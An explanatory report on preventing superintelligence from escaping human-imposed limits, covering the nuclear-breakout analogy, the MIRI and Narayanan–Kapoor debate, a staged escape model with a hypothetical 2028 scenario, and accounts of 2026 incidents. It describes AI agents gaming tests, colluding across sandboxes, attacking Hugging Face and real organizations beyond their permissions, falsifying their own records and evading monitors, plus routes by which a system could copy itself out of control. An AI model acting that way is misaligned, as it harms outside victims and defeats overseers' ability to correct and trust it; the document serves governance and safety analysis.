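# Preventing a breakout of superintelligence from human-imposed limits

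## What a breakout of superintelligence would be

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in almost the same words. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building such systems, reserves the term for AI that goes beyond "full" artificial general intelligence, which can do essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do all of that, and Aguirre compares it to what a large group of top experts could do together.

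A limit is any restriction people place on what an AI can do, how they build it, or what it can reach. Examples include a ceiling on computing power, a sealed network, a rule that a person must approve certain actions, and a treaty. A breakout is the point at which a superintelligence operates with no working human-imposed limit on the harm it can do. A limit can stop working without being removed, as when a law is still in force or a shutdown switch is still installed but no longer restrains the AI.

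### Escape and defection

A breakout can happen in two ways. One is an escape, in which the AI system itself gets past limits that its developers meant to keep. Suppose a company runs a superintelligence on a sealed network to do research. The system finds a flaw in the network's software, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and keeps working there. Nobody at the company chose this, and switching off the original machines no longer stops the system.

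A company or state defects when it abandons limits it had agreed to. Suppose two states promise not to train any model above a certain size. One of them moves chips to an undeclared site, trains a model far above that size, and has a superintelligence working on weapons before the other finds out. A company could deceive a regulator in the same way. A defector can also openly announce that it no longer considers itself bound by the limits.

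The defector may still be giving its system orders, but those orders protect only the defector. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it builds a highly capable AI and keeps control of it. The second danger can lead to the first, because a state hurrying to get ahead in secret has reason to skip the safeguards that would have kept its system under control.

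The two routes call for different defenses. The developer is an ally in preventing escape, since it has every reason to watch its own system and report what it sees. When the danger is defection, the developer is itself under suspicion, so others need evidence that does not depend on its word. They also need to know what preparations it has made to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that enforce rules, addresses the common objection that states would have too much to gain by cheating on an AI agreement. If one side has secretly worked out how to disable the restrictions on its chips, the other may need time to do the same after discovering the breach, and the cheater's lead grows in the meantime.

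Limits can fail without a breakout. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent got out of a training sandbox (an enclosed test environment). This was not a breakout, because the company could still halt training and testing.

### Where the word comes from

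Arms control specialists use "breakout" for a state's rapid move to build a nuclear bomb. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, distinguishes a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, from a technical one, in which it acquires a nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it.

"Breakout time" commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon, which analysts often take to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 4 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). It usually excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself. Other governments care about breakout time because it is how long they would have to intervene. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal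 lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about twelve.

Much of this carries over to AI. Breakout time measures what a state could do but not what it intends to do, and the same is true of a count of its AI chips. Secret sites matter in both cases. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, US intelligence thought that if Iran did try to build a bomb, it would more likely "sneak out" through undeclared facilities than dash for one at the sites inspectors knew. The negotiators accepted that they could not make breakout impossible and tried to make it harder and less attractive.

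Hendrycks and colleagues treat advanced AI chips as the counterpart to uranium, a physical input that states can track and withhold. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies further similarities in verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Inspectors in both fields have to cover companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced cheaters, and account for items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) already uses the word "breakout" for a country secretly advancing its AI during an agreed pause.

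Other parts of the comparison don't hold, and these differences make an AI breakout harder to stop than a nuclear one. A state with enough enriched uranium gas still has to convert it to powder, shape a metal core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association notes that former US officials have estimated this work would take about a year, so a late discovery may still leave time to act. A finished AI model can run immediately on the machines that trained it. One untested bomb also has little military value, while a single AI model can be copied until there are no more chips to run it.

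A superintelligence's escape has no real nuclear counterpart, because uranium leaves a guarded site only if a person takes it out, while a superintelligence might get out on its own. It might also help build its own successor, which no warhead can do.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. This is true of a model's behavior, but less true of the chips, buildings and electricity that a large model needs, which inspectors can count or measure much as they count centrifuges.

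### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, and whoever has them can run the model. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model scores better at some task.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Developers measure the total used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

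A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce one. They first collect and clean data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

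Further training, or post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers may train it on examples from one field, or let it attempt tasks and reward good results. In mathematics and programming, they can base the reward on whether the answer is correct. Pretraining still matters, but most new ability no longer comes from it. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more compute while it works on a problem.

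Developers then connect the model to other software. With a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, it can work as an agent, which plans how to reach a goal, acts, checks the result and acts again, with much less human help than a chatbot needs. The company may deploy the agent internally or offer it to customers. If it offers the agent to customers, it can keep the model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

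Developers do not fully know what abilities training will produce. Aguirre notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text accurately, acquired many capabilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Anyone limiting a training run therefore has to set the limit before knowing what the run will produce.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Aguirre expects progress to become very fast once AI systems are as competent as human researchers at AI research. Gan's model assumes, without estimating the figure, that research on the same compute goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with AI that only automates machine-learning engineering. A speed-up of some kind worries people because every limit has to hold while the system it restrains is getting stronger.

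### Where a limit can apply

The supply of chips is the earliest place to apply a limit. Only a handful of companies make specialized AI hardware, so governments can track who holds it, stop smuggling, or require chips to report their location. These controls are weaker now that developers can increasingly spread training over many sites and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. Chip controls therefore lose more of their effect on developers who are catching up than on whoever reaches superintelligence first.

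Limits can also apply to training. A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use to train or run a model. A capability limit restricts how capable the model may be, by some agreed measure. A developer can also delay training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what people want), according to the company's account quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A limit on pretraining alone would not cover any ability the developer adds afterwards.

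A company's own staff can use a new model before any customer sees it, perhaps on the company's most sensitive research. Limits at this stage might keep the model on isolated machines, deny it access to its own weights, or require a person to approve its experiments. A superintelligence could escape from inside the company, or speed up work on its successor, without going on sale, and a law that covered only commercial products would not apply. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know especially little about systems in internal use. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

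Release is a clear moment for a government or a company to demand tests. For an open-weight model, it is also close to the last moment, because the developer cannot take back or switch off copies that people have downloaded.

Limits on operation apply while a model is running and include monitoring, restrictions on the tools it can use, and the power to shut it down. Aguirre would also cap the compute used to run AI, so that no system can operate too fast. By Aguirre's estimate, a model like those of early 2025 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second to process text at human speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could therefore run roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand copies at once. Models that reason at length may need hundreds or thousands of times more compute per copy, which would reduce the number to between ten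 and a thousand. A superintelligence could need more or less compute than these models, but a lower cap would still mean fewer or slower copies.

### Where things stand in December 2026

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 30, 2026, treats superintelligence as still to come, but it may not be far off. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

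People have proposed limits for years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an annual limit on the growth of frontier capability. More people, and more senior ones, now discuss the subject openly. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that new warnings from within the industry in September 2026 revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control. OpenAI now wants AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Amodei is asking for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says the White House has backed steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry and has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

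Critics think this falls short. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an outright ban. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Much of this dispute depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require China's agreement.

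Limits of any of these kinds have to hold against both escape and defection. Designing them, or judging whether someone else's would hold, involves the following work, roughly in this order:

1. Describe the breakout to prevent, including who or what gets past which limit.
2. Learn from the incidents of 2026 how limits fail in practice.
3. Choose what to limit.
4. Set a capability limit and find a way to measure models against it.
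5. Limit how fast AI may build better AI.
6. Cap compute, and verify that developers keep to the cap.
7. Leave a long enough response window, the time between detecting a breach and the moment when nobody can answer it any longer.
8. Give the limits legal force, and keep them in force.
9. Prepare for a breakout that has already begun.

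## Describing the breakout that is to be prevented

A usable breakout scenario describes one system in one place and follows events from the first failure to the point where no limit works any longer. Engineers need this detail to find particular weaknesses to fix, and inspectors need it to know which early signs to look for. The general warning that "a superintelligence might get out of control" is too vague for either purpose.

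Few published scenarios describe a loss of control concretely. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. It counted a passage as a scenario only if the passage narrated the events leading to an outcome or explained in detail how an AI could cause it. It found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for anyone to estimate its cost.

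The definitions differ widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this includes a model cheating on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when people have no clear path to regaining control, which is much closer to a breakout.

Being able to estimate the cost tests only how a scenario ends. Someone designing limits also needs to know the steps that lead there, and the advice on prevention from Stix and colleagues helps with this. They focus on an AI's circumstances because researchers disagree about which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They divide these circumstances into deployment context (what people use the AI for, and where), affordances (what it can reach and act on) and permissions (what it may do with them).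 For example, a research assistant might work in a company's data center with access to its code and chips, and have permission to start small experiments but not large ones. A scenario needs these details so that readers can work out which limit failed.

A single writer will also overlook many possible failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a more systematic method. The researchers listed the ways that whoever controls an AI could act unsafely or unsafely fail to act, then looked for the causes of each. A language model helped them produce about 250 scenarios. These were too detailed to be useful, so a separate instance of the model sorted them into about 30 general types. In one type, the overseer sees exactly what the AI is doing but does not recognize it as a threat, because nobody had thought of that kind of harm. In another, the overseer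 has stopped checking the AI's work because of its good record.

A scenario precise enough to design against answers these questions:

- What is the system, where does it run, and who oversees it?
- What can it reach, and what may it do without asking?
- What goes wrong first?
- At each later step, what must be true, what could people see, and which limit could stop it?
- When does shutdown stop working, and how much harm could follow?

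The same questions serve for a defection, except that the first thing to go wrong is a decision by a company or a government.

### How severe and how persistent

Stix and colleagues grade outcomes by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

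They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one example, a coding AI wiped a company's live database although its instructions were to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One published scenario has an AI lock administrators out of critical systems, so that hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
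- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 assessment in which the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They found no published figure for the upper line, which marks existential catastrophe, and drew it for illustration.

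They then plotted the 12 concrete scenarios, using economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $1 at the bottom and $550 trillion at the top. Deviation ends at 62, and the least costly scenario, at about $30 billion, scores about 71, so none of the 12 is a deviation. Eight are bounded: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one case each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and human manipulation. The other four end in extinction. The researchers acknowledge that this share may be too high, because extinction is easier to quantify than a partial disaster.

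Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both of the plot's coordinates, which puts every point on the diagonal. An attack that did enormous damage in an hour and then stopped would therefore rank as highly persistent. An escaped system might harm nobody for months, so a breakout scenario should grade persistence separately from the damage done so far and treat persistence as more important.

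### MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would resist control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for about two decades, makes one of the starkest cases for expecting an escape. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Their case rests on four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

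The best-developed opposing view is in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and argue that it will transform society over decades and that people can keep it under control.

MIRI argues that AI will not stall at human level. In about a year, Go AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power.

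Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that capability brings power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

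The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If it can, people add little to a human-AI team. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has already happened in chess, where a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few other real-world tasks are like that.

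MIRI's second premise is that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, which does not require humanlike desires. The chess program Stockfish presumably has none, yet it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can complete long projects in an unpredictable world, and those projects need the same persistence.

In theory, a capable system would try to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off, because either would probably keep it from achieving the goal it has. It would not need a survival instinct to do this. It would also try to gather money, compute and influence, because these help with almost any goal.

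This inference is weaker than its premise. A system can persist at a task without defending it against the people who set it, and developers can try to train a system to treat stopping on request as part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI trained to maximize a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. Their example is a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

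MIRI's third premise is that training would not reliably produce the intended goals. A system can score well in training while pursuing something that only resembles what its developers wanted. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favored people who ate well and had many descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food. Even a perfectly chosen goal would be of little use, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a system or confirming that it is there.

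Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organizations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility. They consider deception an engineering problem that AI can also help solve, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

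Early tests would catch a careless system, but they are much less reassuring about one that recognizes a test and behaves well until it has a real opportunity to take over. MIRI argues that no safe test can include such an opportunity, so good behavior in tests cannot establish how a system would behave if it had one. It cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers planted secret instructions in a model and the model kept them hidden throughout its evaluations. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden aim can survive testing, but it does not measure how often ordinary training would create one.

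The last premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat and destroy humanity. It might take the resources people need to live, eliminate people as potential rivals, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of building on a vast scale. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans, which would mean about two hundred years of thinking every week.

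### Bottlenecks and gradual progress

MIRI accepts that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, because thinking is only part of the work. A car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid some of these delays by planning carefully, running simulations and working with very small machines, which can carry out experiments quickly.

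Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world will slow AI down far more than that. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Generative AI had reached 40% of American adults by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

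The two have kept this view as AI has improved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly warns that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life.

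This is a good argument against a sudden transformation of the economy but a weaker one against a sudden escape. Hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI because they have to reorganize first, but a system copying itself to rented computers would not have to wait for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A superintelligence that a company uses only for its own research would bypass most of the slow steps they describe. It would still need chips, electricity and money, which are bottlenecks people can control.

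Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over its own development gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. Narayanan acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that such a discontinuity would limit how far their framework applies. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But AI can speed up this research without doing all of it, and is already speeding up some of it.

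Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. A commenter on the copy of *The Problem* posted to the LessWrong forum objected that MIRI's case relies heavily on a very fast takeoff. The commenter argued that three years of working with nearly human-level AI before it became clearly superintelligent would make it much harder to say whether a takeover was likely.

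More time would give people more chances to find wrong goals and repair weak limits if they used it, but it would not remove the danger by itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they move too easily from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is an ordinary tool. A scenario should therefore give dates, so that readers who expect a different pace can see which steps would change.

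### The stages of an escape

An escape can be divided into five stages. For each stage, the table lists the general conditions, signs people could look for, and limits that might stop it.

| Stage | What must be true | What people could see | Limits that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | Training has left the system pursuing something its developers did not intend | Cheating on tasks; different behavior when the system appears to think nobody is watching | No use of a model that fails tests for hidden aims; no more capable models until such tests are reliable |
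| Capability beyond oversight | Overseers can no longer judge whether the system's work is sound | Results that nobody can explain; approvals that get quicker as the work gets harder | A capability limit; a cap on how fast the system may run |
| Getting past a limit | The system can reach a weak point, or persuade someone to make an exception | Blocked attempts; unexplained access; repeated requests for more permissions | Isolation; the fewest permissions the job needs; a second limit that does not depend on the first |
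| Gaining money, compute and helpers | The system can pay for or seize machines, and get people or other AIs to act for it | Large customers whom nobody can identify; unexplained payments; machines doing work their owners did not order | Identity checks on anyone renting large amounts of compute; financial controls; better security on other people's computers |
| Shutdown no longer works | The system would survive the largest shutdown that people could carry out | Copies that reappear after removal; officials who hesitate because vital services depend on the system | A tested way to switch off large computing sites, ready beforehand |

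A breakout happens only once every limit, including shutdown, has failed, so OpenAI's sandbox incident does not count as one.

A breakout could also start with a malfunction unrelated to the system's goals. Stix and colleagues think such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment. Limits on what a system can reach would help whether the cause is wrong goals or a malfunction, while a test for hidden aims would miss the malfunction.

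Oversight can fail while people are still nominally in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every action, either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, automatic cutoffs, and simpler, more reliable AIs that watch more capable ones. All of these require people to decide in advance what counts as a warning sign, which gets harder once they can no longer understand the system's work.

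Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is most useful for the next two stages. They would let capabilities grow but prevent AI from turning them into power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires. Stix and colleagues also recommend limiting access this way, and add that a very capable AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. But the more a company wants from a superintelligence, the more access it will be inclined to give. MIRI gives the extreme example of a superintelligence buried deep underground with no connections, which could do no harm but which nobody would have a reason to build.

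An escaped system may find human helpers more easily than sceptics suggest, because it could pay contractors a fair price for ordinary work without telling them who the customer was. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in tests of AI persuasion are asked for little, at most something like giving up a £20 bonus to charity. But an escaped system might not need that kind of persuasion to hire contractors.

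The moment when shutdown stops working is the hardest to identify. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happened, and the damage may come much later. MIRI expects shutdown to become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI. That could happen before any escape, since the stages need not come in order. A scenario writer can still define the moment clearly as the first day on which even the largest shutdown officials could order would leave a working copy of the system somewhere.

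An escape requires all five stages to succeed, and the chance of that depends on how closely the stages are related. If each had an even chance of success and they were independent, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%. But they are not independent, since a system able to deceive its overseers is probably also good at finding weak points and obtaining money. If one ability were enough for all five stages, the chance could be close to 50%. Using several limits therefore adds real protection only if the same ability cannot defeat them all.

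### A sample scenario

In March 2028, a company runs a superintelligence in a single data center to design better AI. The system can read the company's code and start small experiments, but a person must approve large experiments and any outside connection. Training has left it pursuing high scores on its research tasks, whether or not the research is sound. Its results are now too complex for the staff to follow, so they check only one in fifty, and they approve requests in a minute instead of a day. A lower capability limit would have kept the results simple enough to follow. In the third week, the system gets approval for an outside connection to buy data and uses the connection to copy itself onto a rented machine. The copying sends out far more data than the purchase requires, and a fixed cap on outgoing data would have blocked it. By the sixth week, the copies are earning money from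 online work and paying contractors, who believe they work for an ordinary firm, to rent more machines. The companies renting out the machines have never identified several large new customers, and a law requiring them to check would have exposed the copies. On May 15, copies are running in six countries, and at least one would survive the largest shutdown that the six governments could jointly order. The breakout happens that day, although the system has not yet hurt anyone. If the governments act a week earlier, they can still remove every copy, but only by closing dozens of data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, which makes the event a bounded loss of control. If they act a week later, nobody can promise that the harm will ever stop, and a strict loss of control becomes possible.

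## What the incidents of 2026 show about limits failing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents was a superintelligence, but the incident included some form of every early stage of the escape described above.

Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers all of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers July 7 to 13. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards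 or how training had produced the behavior, so OpenAI's account is the only one on those points.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data, the "flag", by using one particular weakness, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no permitted way to communicate, but they shared a service for installing software.

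ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

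On July 8, an agent with an impossible task used the shared service to leave a message asking for help. METR found that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, recruited one another and ran joint projects on how to cheat. They had worked out the flags within hours, but after reading ExploitGym's paper they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, hoping that other people's test runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to look up the answers. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how agents got the flags.

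Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some left, and others rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

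At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small ways. METR found that the agents' aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a falsified record would also mislead a person who relied on it.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, by which time the agents were attacking its research systems too. Staff connected the two cases on July 20, twelve days after the agents regained access to the internet.

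OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the software service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. The repair also wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, the agents had a new board. Wiping the old one had not changed the research model, which had done part of its training while that board was in use.

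Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to shut down and redesign a misbehaving system long before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI's staff saw misbehavior three times in the six weeks before the attack but kept testing. One company's mistakes do not refute their general claim, but they are a reason not to count on early warnings unless someone has a duty to act on them.

The technical limits also had a common weakness. One was meant to keep the agents off the internet and another to keep them apart, but both depended on the shared software service, which the agents used to defeat them.

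Monitoring might have made up for this. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for.

### The damage and the two pauses

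The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also made some private test data public. Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19. It reported all work with that family of research models shut down by July 23, but then found another version in use and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version, even on its own machines.

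In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. The policy promised a pause at that level, and several safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models already seemed to have reached it. Such a threshold restrains a company only once the company decides that a model has crossed it.

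OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

The September pause followed a different escape, on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Detection had improved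 from days to minutes since July, but the response had not improved as much.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced this hours after disclosing that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Training resumed about four weeks later, on October 23, without internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better for a company to learn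 of such flaws from its own test than from a victim, but the results also suggest that no one should treat a sandbox as finished.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

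All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The only limit was that false statement, so the models had no barrier to defeat.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company and got into a database. It recognized that the company was real and continued anyway.
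- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Earlier it had tried, and failed, to get money for a phone number that it needed to open an email account.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
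- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

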